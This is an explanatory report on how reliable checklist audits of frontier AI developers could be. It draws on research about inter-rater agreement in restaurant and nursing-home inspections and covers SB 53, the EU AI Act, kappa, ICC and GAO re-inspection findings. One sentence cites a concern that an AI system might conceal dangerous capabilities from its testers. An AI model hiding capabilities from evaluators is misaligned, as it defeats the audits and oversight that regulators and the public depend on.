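# How reliable are checklist-based audits of AI developers? What research on restaurant and nursing home inspections suggests

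## How checklist audits work and what makes a score trustworthy

In a checklist audit, an outsider checks an organisation against a fixed list of criteria and usually combines the results into a score or grade. Health departments use this method to grade restaurants, and US state agencies use it to inspect nursing homes. In the past few years, non-profit groups, hired auditors and regulators have begun to apply it to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

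Anyone who relies on such a score assumes that a different auditor would have given about the same score, and that developers with better scores are safer. Hardly anyone has tested either assumption for AI developers, although legislators have started to write audits into law and the public reads the published grades. Researchers have been testing both assumptions for restaurants and nursing homes for decades, and their results are probably the best available guide to how trustworthy AI audit scores will be.

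Assessments of AI developers currently take three forms. One is the public scorecard, in which an outside group reads what the developers have published and marks them all against the same criteria. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria for the non-profit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Scorecard items can be quite specific. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), an indicator from the scorecard of another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, compares eight developers on the testing that outsiders do before a model's release.

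In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit with inside access as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on "deep, secure access to non-public ...". They grade these audits on four assurance levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. They also worry that auditing could decline into a "checkbox exercise".

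The remaining form is the regulatory check, in which an official compares a developer's documents, and perhaps its models, with what the law demands.

### The law in late 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with stricter requirements for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These larger developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, a policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures taken in response, the security of unreleased models, and the use of third parties to assess the danger. For each new model, these developers must also publish summaries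 of their risk assessments and disclose the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement.

SB 53 does not require developers to hire an auditor. As the disclosure clause is worded, a developer that used no outside evaluator would seem to comply by reporting that fact. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, and a developer commits a violation if it fails to follow its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues observe that it remains legally unclear what counts as such a failure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), written by Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind this approach. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. The paper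 concludes that California still has to strengthen its supply of evaluation and assessment.

State law has since moved from disclosure towards auditing. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 requiring annual independent audits of major frontier developers. In September, California's governor signed two bills. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither bill has an immediate effect on any model, and de Boer notes in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that the registry need not operate in full until January 2029. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups New York's frontier AI law with the Californian and Illinois statutes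 as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. A Code of Practice explains how. Signing is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a company may show compliance in other appropriate ways, but most of the relevant companies have signed. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. A company is exempt if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe, or if it cannot secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

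Enforcement began only a few months ago, on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to models, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office can also commission independent evaluations, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* interprets as including access to source code. The European Commission's official guidance note, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes technical dialogues with companies as the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases in which dialogue falls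 short.

These are considerable powers, and the independence standards in California's registry may well keep out auditors with something to sell. But two independent auditors who see every document can still reach different verdicts, because they can differ in how they turn a checklist into a score.

### From a list to a score

The designer of a checklist first writes the items, each a single criterion that an assessor can judge met or unmet. Most checklists also allow for degrees of failure, since one unwashed knife is less serious than a kitchen full of them. The designer then assigns each item points according to how much they think it matters. The assessor adds up the points, and cut-offs convert the total into a pass or fail, a letter grade or a star rating.

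In New York City's restaurant inspections, for example, inspectors add points for violations, so lower totals are better. In *How We Score and Grade*, the New York City Health Department sorts violations into three classes by the danger to the public. A public health hazard, such as food at the wrong temperature, adds at least 7 points. A critical violation, such as serving a salad without washing it, adds at least 5, and a general violation, such as failing to sanitise utensils properly, adds at least 2. The inspector then rates how extensive each violation is on a scale of five "condition levels". A total of 0 to 13 points earns an A, 14 to 27 a B, and 28 or more a C.

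The New York City Health Department's *Food Service Establishment Inspection Procedures*, the rule behind the grades, lists the points for every item at every level of severity. Cold food held above 41°F adds 7, 8, 9 or 10 points at levels I to IV, and 28 at level V, which is enough for a C by itself. If an inspector finds some cold food too warm (level I, 7 points) and some raw vegetables that weren't washed properly before cutting (level I, 5 points), the total is 12 and the restaurant gets an A. If the inspector also notices a badly sanitised utensil, 2 more points bring the total to 14 and the restaurant loses its A. It also loses the A if the inspector misses the utensil but rates the warm food at level III instead of level I. The same kitchen can therefore get different grades depending on what the inspector notices and how serious it looks to them.

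If a restaurant scores 14 or more on the first visit, an inspector returns unannounced at least a week later, typically within a month, and bases the grade on that second visit. Every restaurant therefore has two chances at an A in each inspection cycle. Inspectors also visit restaurants with poor scores more often. After a score of 28 or more, the next cycle starts within 90 to 150 days, compared with about a year for a restaurant that earned its A on the first visit.

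Cities choose different weights and cut-offs. According to the City of Boston's *How we grade restaurants and food trucks*, each restaurant starts with 100 points and loses 10 for a violation with a high risk of foodborne illness, 7 for another critical violation and 2 for a non-critical one. An A requires at least 94. A restaurant whose only violation is food at an unsafe temperature therefore scores 90 and gets a B in Boston, but it would still get an A in New York unless the violation was at the worst level.

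Nursing home inspections are much more extensive. Nearly all US nursing homes take payment from Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. In return, the federal agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), requires an unannounced inspection at least every 15 months. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) describe the procedure in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*. A state agency sends a team of up to five trained inspectors, including at least one registered nurse, who stay for 4.9 days on average. After meeting the staff and touring the building, they select residents for long interviews and investigate particular areas of concern. Their manual is almost 900 pages long, and they can cite a home for over 200 possible violations, in areas such as infection control, food and residents' quality of life.

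Inspectors rate the scope and severity of each breach they cite, which is called a deficiency. Scope is the extent of the problem, which LAO's *You Asked... We Answered* (2026), a notice for nursing homes, lists as isolated, pattern or widespread. Severity ranges from a potential for minimal harm to immediate jeopardy. The two ratings place the deficiency on a grid that determines its points.

CMS turns the points into stars by ranking homes within each state, which allows for differences between states. According to CMS's *Five Star State Level Cut Point Tables* (2026), the best 10% of homes receive five stars for their inspections, the next 70% are divided equally among four, three and two stars, and the bottom 20% receive one star. So if every home in a state improved by the same amount, no home's stars would change. CMS then combines the inspection stars with measures of staffing and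 quality into an overall rating, in which the inspection counts most.

Inspection findings have serious consequences for a nursing home beyond its star rating. Gandhi and colleagues report that a home must submit a plan to correct each deficiency, that inspectors return up to three times to check, and that a home with uncorrected deficiencies after six months risks losing its contracts with CMS.

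### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far a score would stay the same with another auditor or on another day. Validity is how far the score reflects what it is meant to measure, which here is safety. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, inspectors could all agree on how many chairs a restaurant has, but the count wouldn't help predict food poisoning.

Measuring reliability is more complicated than it looks. In a hypothetical example, two auditors independently assess the same AI developer against the same 50-item checklist, marking each item pass or fail.

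| | Auditor B passes the item | Auditor B fails the item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auditor A passes the item** | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| **Auditor A fails the item** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | 44 | 6 | 50 |

Each auditor reports 6 failures, and the two gave the same verdict on 42 of the 50 items, a raw agreement of 84%. Only 2 items appear on both lists of failures, so the audit is less reliable than the matching totals and high agreement would lead a reader to think. A developer that fixed everything on Auditor A's list would still fail 4 of the 6 items on Auditor B's.

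Raw agreement hides this because the developer passes most items, and two people who pass most items will agree often whatever they look at. If each auditor had picked 6 failures out of a hat, they would both pass an item with probability 0.88 × 0.88 and both fail it with probability 0.12 × 0.12. That comes to 0.789, so chance alone would produce about 79% agreement. Kappa is a statistic that removes this part:

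kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.24. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would give and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, so the two auditors are about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Kappa depends on how common failures are. Suppose the auditors again disagree on 8 items, but this time both pass 21 and both fail 21. Raw agreement is still 84%, but chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.68. Some statisticians consider this dependence a defect and prefer other measures for lists on which nearly everything passes. For an audit, it is arguably the right behaviour, because the purpose of an audit is to find the few failures. Either way, a kappa is hard to interpret without the failure rate.

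Gandhi and colleagues found that nursing home inspections between 2013 and 2019 turned up an average of 5.4 deficiencies, out of more than 200 possible. If two teams each cited 5.4 deficiencies at random from a list of 200, they would agree on about 95% of the items. Inspectors could therefore agree 95% of the time without having any skill.

Kappa deals with verdicts on single items. For totals, researchers generally use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored:

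ICC = variance from real differences / (variance from real differences + variance from auditor error)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) cannot be calculated from one developer, even if two auditors' totals match, because it compares the disagreement between auditors with the spread between organisations. Suppose many auditors apply the 50-item list to many developers. An auditor's count of failures typically differs from the true count by 2 items (a standard deviation of 2, so a variance of 4), and the true counts differ between developers with a standard deviation of 3 (a variance of 9). The ICC is then 9 / (9 + 4), or 0.69. If the developers were more alike, with a standard deviation of 1, the ICC would fall to 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.20, and most of the ranking would be noise, even though the auditors were just as careful. This could happen to a scorecard of companies that copy each other's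 policies.

Versions of the ICC differ in whether they count differences in auditors' leniency as error. If one auditor always finds three more failures than a colleague, the two still rank developers in the same order. A version that measures consistency ignores the gap, while one that measures absolute agreement counts it as error. Consistency may be enough for a league table. Absolute agreement matters when a law or contract penalizes developers for scoring below a pass mark, because a gap of three items can decide whether they pass.

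A reliable score may still lack validity if, for instance, the checklist omits the most dangerous practices or gives credit for a written procedure that nobody follows. The most demanding test is predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts later outcomes such as illness, death or incidents. Under the standard assumptions of test theory, a score's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. An ICC of 0.20 limits the correlation to about 0.45, even if the items are perfectly chosen and the outcome is perfectly recorded, so it makes sense to check whether auditors agree before checking whether their scores predict harm.

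### Why restaurants and nursing homes

Both questions need data that few kinds of inspection supply: many sites, repeated visits to each, and a record of harm that does not come from the inspectors. Restaurant inspections are numerous enough. New York's inspectors visited about 24,000 restaurants a year when the city described its system in 2012, and Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. Restaurants are also the standard example of a public grade meant to change behaviour. In theory, Ho explains, a letter grade at the entrance helps customers avoid risky restaurants, and the prospect of losing customers gives the owner a reason to clean up. The harm is foodborne illness, which health authorities can count, though imperfectly.

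There are fewer nursing homes than restaurants, but the records on them are far better. The figures in Gandhi and colleagues imply about 15,500 routine inspections a year. Homes report daily staffing from payroll data, and they must assess each resident at admission, at discharge and at regular intervals in between. Because almost all residents are enrolled in Medicare, researchers can see deaths in Medicare's data even when a resident dies elsewhere. Researchers can therefore observe what a home does between inspections and what happens to its residents, which is unusual.

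Almost none of this is available for AI developers. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies, which were all that had published a safety framework by then. With twelve organisations, a correlation of 0.5 between audit score and later harm would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.8. With that result, the score could still be either useless or excellent as a predictor of harm.

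The criteria can also change. A restaurant owner cannot rewrite the health code, but under SB 53 a large developer has to comply with a framework that it wrote and may alter, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The systems being audited change even faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", as the developer adjusts its models and the software around them. A reliability study has to distinguish disagreement between auditors from changes at the company, and with AI there is little time to do so.

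Nobody can validate a score by waiting for enough catastrophes to test it against. The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Stelling and colleagues argue that older industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, and that this may not work for AI, where some harms could be irreversible or global and a system might conceal dangerous capabilities from its testers. Less serious incidents are more promising as data. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, but the annual public report, which begins in 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so outsiders will not be able to match incidents to particular companies' scores from that report alone.

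AI audits may have one advantage over restaurant inspections, because two people who score a published safety framework can read exactly the same text, with as much time as they like. Conditions in a kitchen can change between noon and four o'clock, so two restaurant inspectors who disagree may both be right. However, an inspector can use a thermometer to determine whether food is too warm, while an AI auditor has no such instrument for deciding whether a company's written plan to limit a risk is adequate.

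## Two inspectors at the same site: how often they disagree

To separate disagreement between inspectors from changes at the site, a researcher has to have two inspectors assess the same site at the same time without conferring. Few researchers have done this. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) knew of almost no such studies of any inspectorate in any country, apart from a handful on nursing homes. The studies are expensive and intrude on the organisation under inspection. Regulators also fear the results, because a defence lawyer could use them to argue that the inspectors' verdicts are arbitrary.

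### Paired inspectors in King County's restaurants

The best evidence on restaurants comes from the health department of Seattle and King County, which inspects about 11,000 food businesses. The department was planning to post public ratings, but many of its staff doubted that the ratings would be accurate. According to Stanford Lawyer, Becky Elias, who managed the food programme, recognised these worries in *Fudging the Nudge* and called its author, Daniel Ho. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports the trial they then ran, which randomly assigned half of the food inspectors to peer review while the other half carried on as before.

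In *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar* (Elias, 2017), each inspector in the peer review group spent one day a week for 16 weeks visiting full-service restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The restaurants were outside both inspectors' usual areas, and the pair took turns leading. Each inspector scored the violations independently before the two compared forms.

Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, report that the two inspectors cited major items of the health code differently in 60% of inspections. An inspection counts towards that figure even if the pair differed on only one item. On a hypothetical form with 25 major items, a 3.6% chance of disagreement on each would be enough to produce it, if the disagreements were independent (1 − 0.964^25 = 0.60). So the inspectors may well have agreed on more than 95% of items. That would be little evidence of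 skill, since most restaurants comply with most items, and a restaurant's grade could still depend on the one item in dispute.

Public Health Insider's *Two heads are better than one* (2016), the health department's own account, stresses that inspectors who had watched the same kitchen generally agreed on the risks but differed in how they documented them. Ho reports that they also disagreed about how large a risk was and what the code meant in the circumstances. The federal model code, on which local codes draw, runs to nearly 800 pages. In one Seattle restaurant, two inspectors saw the same Caesar dressing made with raw eggs and could not agree on whether to cite it.

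Some of the disagreement comes from the discretion inspectors have. One training exercise in Elias's slides concerns a rule that lets restaurants keep food unrefrigerated if they discard it within four hours and have written procedures for doing so. In the exercise, a restaurant labels its cooked meat with the right discard times, but the manager can't find the procedures, and inspectors have never seen this restaurant use the method. According to the model answer, the inspector could mark the item as compliant and ask for the procedures by the next visit. A stricter colleague could reply that the code requires written procedures and the restaurant had none to show.

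The department used the paired visits to find the items that caused the most confusion. It wrote standards for the common violations that inspectors scored inconsistently, and the peer review group worked through them in weekly meetings. In these meetings, inspectors judged photographs from the field and discussed where the code left them a choice. Earlier training had been mostly lectures.

Ho then compared the two groups on more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors carried out alone. Peer review raised the number of violations inspectors cited by 17% to 19%. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anything, so the gap between lenient and strict inspectors narrowed.

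The assignment was random, so the programme very probably caused the rise, but the trial cannot separate the effect of the paired visits from that of the training. The evidence that the programme made inspectors more consistent is weaker. Ho wrote only that variability "appeared" to decrease, and Ho and Elias later acknowledged that substantial differences between inspectors remained. Some of the extra citations may also have been wrong, since nobody had an independent record of the true violations in those 28,000 inspections.

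The programme took fairly little extra time. Elias estimated that it raised the time each inspector spent on meetings and training from 145 to 189 hours a year, or from 7% to 9% of working time. The county made peer review permanent. *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* (Ashwood, Elias and Ho, 2021) found that in the paired visits, inspectors cited critical violations, the ones most directly linked to illness, much more reliably than non-critical ones. For that reason, the county based its public ratings on critical violations alone.

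### Two teams in the same nursing home

*Reliability of the Nursing Home Survey Process* (Lee, Gajewski and Thompson, 2006) reports a similar comparison in Kansas, where a team from the home's own region and a team from another region inspected each home together. The two teams generally agreed on the number of deficiencies, with an intraclass correlation of 0.87 for all deficiencies and 0.76 for those involving actual harm or immediate jeopardy. But in many cases they disagreed about which regulation the home had breached, or about the scope and severity of the breach. Lee and colleagues concluded that the inspections were reliable in aggregate but only moderately reliable for individual citations.

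Ordinary inspections are probably less consistent than these figures suggest. Both teams had the same information, so the study measured differences in interpretation. In normal practice, two teams would also arrive on different days and interview different residents.

One reason inspection teams agree more on the total number of deficiencies than on individual items is that they can file the same problem under different rules. Braithwaite and Braithwaite give the example of a home that restrains a resident inappropriately, which may breach the rules on restraint, following the physician's orders, the resident's choice and freedom of movement. If one team cites the restraint rule and the other cites freedom of movement, each adds one deficiency to its total, so the totals match but an item-by-item comparison shows two disagreements.

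The other reason is that mistakes cancel out. A team that misses a breach in the kitchen may be too harsh about one in the bathroom, and the longer the list, the more such errors offset one another. The Spearman–Brown formula from test theory shows how strong this effect can be. If a list has n items and each has reliability r, then

reliability of the total = (n × r) / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A single item with a reliability of 0.10 is close to useless, but the total of 60 such items has a reliability of 6 / 6.9, or 0.87, which happens to match the Kansas figure. The formula assumes that every item is an equally noisy measure of the same underlying quality, and that an inspector's errors on different items are unrelated. Leniency violates the second assumption, because a team that gives homes the benefit of the doubt on every item makes errors in the same direction, and adding more items doesn't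 cancel them.

So a total may be good enough for ranking homes while the list of deficiencies that each home has to correct is shaky.

Raters also agree much more on some items than on others. *The Resident Assessment Instrument-Minimum Data Set 2.0 quality indicators*, a systematic review, includes a study by Mor and colleagues of 22 quality indicators, which researchers derive from standard assessments of nursing home residents. Average kappas ranged from 0.23 to 0.87. Raters agreed very well (above 0.8) on how many residents were incontinent, were underweight, had feeding tubes or took antipsychotic drugs. They agreed poorly on infections (0.39) and on residents with little or no activity (0.23). Raters can easily see a feeding tube, but they have to judge how much activity counts as "little". Agreement also varied between homes. In 18% of homes, kappas were above 0.75 on at least 12 indicators,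 while in 16% they were below 0.4 on more than six. An instrument's average kappa may therefore be a poor guide to agreement at any particular site.

### When inspectors agree and are both wrong

Suppose a nursing home has ten serious problems and two teams report the same five. They would get a perfect score in a reliability study that measures agreement. To discover the other five problems, somebody has to compare the teams' reports with those of a stricter or better-informed inspector.

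CMS, the federal agency that pays for the state inspections, does this on a small scale by sending its own inspectors to re-inspect a sample of homes from scratch. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has analysed the results several times. According to GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2010), the federal team should arrive 10 to 30 working days after the state team and be the same size, and its sample should include at least half of the residents the state team sampled. If the federal inspectors find a deficiency that the state team did not cite, they must decide whether the state team should have cited it on the evidence available at the time. This step is meant to exclude problems that arose after the first visit.

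Federal inspectors made 976 of these comparisons in fiscal years 2002 to 2007. According to GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008), the state team had missed at least one serious deficiency, meaning actual harm or immediate jeopardy, in about 15% of them. In about 70%, it had missed a deficiency at the next level down, with the potential for more than minimal harm. State teams most often missed problems with the quality of care, such as preventing pressure sores and making sure that residents ate and drank enough. In its 2010 update, GAO put the rate of missed serious deficiencies at 12.3% for fiscal 2008. The rate had moved between 11.1% and 17.5% since 2002, without a clear trend.

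A miss rate of 15% is high, given that most homes have no serious deficiency to miss. In fiscal 2007, state inspectors cited about one home in five for a serious deficiency. Very roughly, for every four homes where state inspectors reported serious harm or danger, there were three where they overlooked some. The comparison is crude because some homes belong in both groups and CMS does not choose homes for re-inspection at random. For the second reason, GAO warns against projecting its figures onto all state inspections.

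States differed widely in how often their inspectors missed serious deficiencies. From 2002 to 2007, federal inspectors found such misses in at least a quarter of their comparisons in nine states, and none in seven. Some of this spread must be chance. South Dakota, the worst state in the 2010 update, had misses in 5 of 14 comparisons, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 61%. But the states' own citation rates also vary more than differences in care are likely to explain. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2005) reported that inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 6% of homes in one state and 54% in another. In five large states where serious citations had fallen significantly, 8% to 33% of the federal comparisons found serious deficiencies that the state had missed, so part of the apparent improvement in care may have come from state inspectors citing fewer of the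 problems that existed.

For *Nursing Homes* (2009), GAO surveyed inspectors, 2,340 of whom replied, and the directors of 50 state agencies. Some 46% of inspectors said that weaknesses in the inspection method, such as too many tasks, led to missed or incorrect deficiencies at least sometimes. This included 37% of all inspectors who answered "sometimes" and fewer than 9% who answered frequently or always. Nearly two-thirds of directors said that inexperienced staff led to understatement at least sometimes. In the nine states with the most missed deficiencies, 29% of inspectors said their initial training had not prepared them to rate scope and severity, compared with 16% in the ten states with the fewest.

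In five states, 40% of inspectors also reported that their agency had at least one practice of not citing certain deficiencies. Directors in seven states said that pressure from the industry or from legislators may have compromised inspections. Such practices could raise agreement between inspectors, since colleagues who have learned to omit the same deficiencies will produce matching reports.

The federal inspectors are an imperfect reference too. They decide whether the state team should have seen what they saw, and GAO counted deficiencies that state teams missed or rated too low, but not those that state teams cited wrongly. Still, comparing state teams with federal inspectors can detect leniency that state teams share, which comparing two state teams cannot. AI audits would need a similar check, such as a second team with more time and deeper access that repeats a sample of audits.

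### A few broad standards or many detailed rules?

Braithwaite and Braithwaite argue that when inspectors disagree about what a rule means, writing a more precise rule can make the problem worse. One precise rule may be easier to apply than a vague one, but hundreds of precise rules are harder to apply consistently than a short list of broad standards.

The researchers' main evidence comes from Australia, which replaced its nursing home rules in 1987 with 31 standards. Some were vague, such as those calling for a "homelike environment" or respect for residents' dignity, and the researchers had expected them to be hopelessly unreliable. To test this, they sent an experienced nurse to about 50 homes at the same time as the government's team of two or three inspectors, and barred the two sides from discussing the standards during the visit. Each side rated every standard as met, requiring action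 or requiring urgent action. They gave the same rating for homelike environment in 88% of homes, and the reliability coefficient for the total score was 0.93. When they disagreed, it was as often because they had collected different information as because they had interpreted the standard differently.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite contrast this with three American studies. The table adds the later one from Kansas.

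| Homes | Timing of the two inspections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, about 50 | Same time | Reliability of total score: 0.93 |
| Kansas | Same time | Reliability of total deficiencies: 0.87 |
| New York and Massachusetts, 13 | Same time | Both teams cited 58% of the deficiencies that either cited |
| Tennessee, 21 | One day apart | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first had cited |
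| Wisconsin project, 20 | About 30 days apart | Both teams cited 8% of the deficiencies that either cited |

Changes at the homes cannot easily explain the low American figures. Homes tend to fix problems after an inspection, so the second team should find less, but in Tennessee it found twice as much as the first.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched 103 inspections in the United States and Australia and concluded that American inspectors had too many rules to use. There were over 500 federal standards by 1986, and with state rules added, most inspectors were nominally checking more than a thousand. One inspector said of the state rules, "We use 10 percent of them repeatedly." A team would notice that something was wrong and then search the list for a rule that covered it. Depending on how hard they searched, they might find one breach, or three, or none. They then ticked "met" for the remaining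 rules without reading them. The Australian teams had only 31 standards, so they could discuss each one, and they had to give the home's managers reasons for each rating.

The vague wording caused less trouble than expected because inspectors had a way to settle what it meant. The researchers observe that two inspectors will never agree on what counts as nice food, but they can agree on whether the residents generally like the food. This may not carry over to AI developers, because a criterion such as "adequate" risk mitigation is just as broad and there are no residents to ask.

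Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that all the studies are small and flawed, and that their own provides no evidence on consistency between Australian states, which they suspect is poor. Australia and the United States also differ in much besides the length of their lists. For example, 93% of Australia's directors of nursing had attended a course on the standards. A longer list also gives inspectors more ways to record the same problem, which lowers measured agreement. Braithwaite and Braithwaite accept this point but deny that it excuses the American system, since a home that receives inconsistent citations is no better off for knowing that the cause is statistical.

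A more serious problem is that the figures in the table measure different things. The Australian coefficient is for totals, while the low American figures are for individual citations. Kansas comes close to Australia on totals, although the federal list had shrunk to about 200 standards by then. Agreement on ratings also gives higher figures than overlap between citations. The two imaginary auditors of the 50-item checklist agreed on 84% of items, but of the 10 failures that either found, both found only 2, an overlap of 20%.

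The Australian homes met 18 of the 31 standards on average. If 88% agreement was typical of the whole list, the nurse and the team would have shared roughly three-quarters of the failures that either found. That is still better than the 58% in New York and Massachusetts, where both teams also visited at the same time. So the Australian inspectors probably did agree more often, but the difference is much smaller than a comparison of 0.93 with 8% would imply.

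Mor and colleagues' results also limit the argument, because raters agreed best on the most concrete indicators. This suggests that precision does help with a single item. The Braithwaites object to adding precise items until nobody can apply them all. A designer could accept both findings and write a short list of concrete items, if such a list could cover the important risks.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite take most seriously the objection that Australian inspectors may have agreed because they did not look very hard. One standard required homes to help residents keep control of their financial affairs. Inspectors checked it by asking the person in charge of the accounts to explain the system, looking at the paperwork, and asking residents and visitors about problems. Two teams that did this would reach the same rating. If one team had fully audited the accounts, it might have discovered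 fraud, and the teams would then have disagreed because one was more accurate. American inspectors had to watch staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, which Australian inspectors consistently failed to uncover. Two people who score an AI developer from its published safety framework could likewise agree because neither has looked at what the company actually does.

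## What inspection records show about lenient inspectors and rising grades

Few researchers have been able to send two inspectors to the same site, but health departments keep records of hundreds of thousands of routine inspections. A record typically lists the restaurant, the date, the violations and the score, and sometimes includes a code for the inspector. With enough records, a researcher can compare inspectors, follow a restaurant from one visit to the next, and count how many scores barely meet a cut-off.

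A report with only two violations could come from a clean kitchen or a lenient inspector, because the records don't include the kitchen's true condition that day. Makofske (2022), in *Disclosure Policy Design and Regulatory Agent Behavior*, warns that a regulator could easily mistake under-reporting for an improvement caused by public grades. Researchers therefore look for patterns in the records that cleanliness can't explain.

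New York City ostensibly assigns restaurant inspectors at random, so over a year each should see a similar mix of kitchens. But the city Comptroller's audit of the 2008 fiscal year, as Ho recounts, found that some inspectors gave restaurants an average of 15 violation points and others an average of 50. Each of these inspectors had made more than 100 inspections, so luck is very unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

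### How well one score predicts the next

If some restaurants are usually cleaner than others and inspectors can tell, a restaurant that does well on one inspection should tend to do well on the next. Ho tested this mainly in San Diego and New York.

San Diego scores restaurants out of 100. A restaurant's first score explained 24% of the variation in its second (a correlation of about 0.49). Restaurants that scored at least 95 had an 80% chance of scoring that high the next time, compared with 47% for those that had scored lower.

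In New York, a restaurant's first score explained less than 2% of the variation in its second, a correlation of at most about 0.14. A restaurant with a first score in the A range had a 37% chance of scoring in the A range at the start of the next inspection cycle. The chance was 27% for a restaurant in the B range and 20% for one in the C range. Per Se, a restaurant with three Michelin stars, received 23 points, then 8 on its reinspection, then 41 in the next cycle.

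If a score is meant to measure a restaurant's usual standard, the correlation between two of its scores estimates their reliability. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of about six New York inspections is as informative about a restaurant as one San Diego inspection. Real changes in the kitchen between visits lower both correlations, so two inspectors visiting together would probably agree more than these figures suggest.

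However, San Diego loses most of this information when it converts scores to letters. Of 8,941 graded restaurants, eight had a B and none had a C. The share with an A was similar in North Carolina (99%), South Carolina (97%) and Louisville (94%). New York was the only one of the five grading jurisdictions where grades varied much, but its scores were the least consistent of all ten jurisdictions. So customers could learn little from the letter grade in either city, because almost every San Diego restaurant had an A and New York's grades were based on inconsistent scores.

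### Did New York's complicated form cause the inconsistency?

Ho's explanation is that New York's form is too demanding for inspectors. The research team matched its violations with those on San Diego's form. New York's form had 68 scored violations and San Diego's had 48, although the two covered mostly the same conduct. San Diego has one item for rodents, insects and other animals, worth 2 or 4 points. New York has separate items for rats, mice, roaches and flies, each worth 5, 6, 7, 8 or 28 points. A New York restaurant gets 6 points for 30 fresh mouse droppings in one area and 7 points for 31.

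New York's point values are also large compared with the margin for an A. In San Diego, a restaurant can lose 10 points and still get an A, and a major violation takes off up to 4. New York allows 13 points for an A, and hot food at the wrong temperature counts for at least 7 of them.

The other eight jurisdictions fit this explanation fairly well. All of them used much simpler scoring sheets than New York and had more consistent results. Florida's results were the closest to New York's in inconsistency. It had over 1,000 possible violations, but its inspection form listed only 68, so whether its system counts as complicated depends on which list is used.

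Ho also considered several rival explanations:

- **Specialisation.** New York's inspectors divide their time between restaurants and other sites, which might make them less expert. But Los Angeles inspectors specialise even less than San Diego's, and their scores are about as consistent.
- **Penalties.** New York collects over $30 million a year in restaurant fines, which could encourage inspectors to find violations. Chicago and Florida also had stronger penalties and relatively low consistency. But Seattle, which rarely fined anyone, was about as inconsistent as they were.
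- **Appeals.** Restaurants can challenge their scores at a hearing. Ho compared scores before and after successful appeals and found no appreciable difference in consistency.
- **Letter grades.** New York's scores were just as inconsistent before it introduced grades in 2010, so the pressure of grading can't be the main cause.
- **Restaurants' responses.** A bad score gives a restaurant a reason to clean up, which weakens the correlation. But there was no meaningful correlation even among restaurants that scored in the A range both times.

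Other differences remain, such as New York's shorter experience with scoring and its poor supervision of inspectors. Ten jurisdictions are too few to separate the effects of all these differences, and Ho accepts that the question will stay open until someone tests different forms experimentally.

The Comptroller's figures also suggest that differences in leniency are only part of the problem. If the 67 inspectors' averages followed a bell curve, a range of 35 points would imply a standard deviation of about 7. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 15, so differences between inspectors would account for very roughly a quarter of the variance. Removing those differences would raise the correlation between successive scores from 0.14 to only about 0.19. Most of the noise would therefore come from inconsistency in each inspector's own scoring and from what is going on in the kitchen at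 the time of the visit. A complicated form could well make inspectors less consistent, as the Braithwaites' work on nursing homes would predict.

### Inspectors who keep coming back

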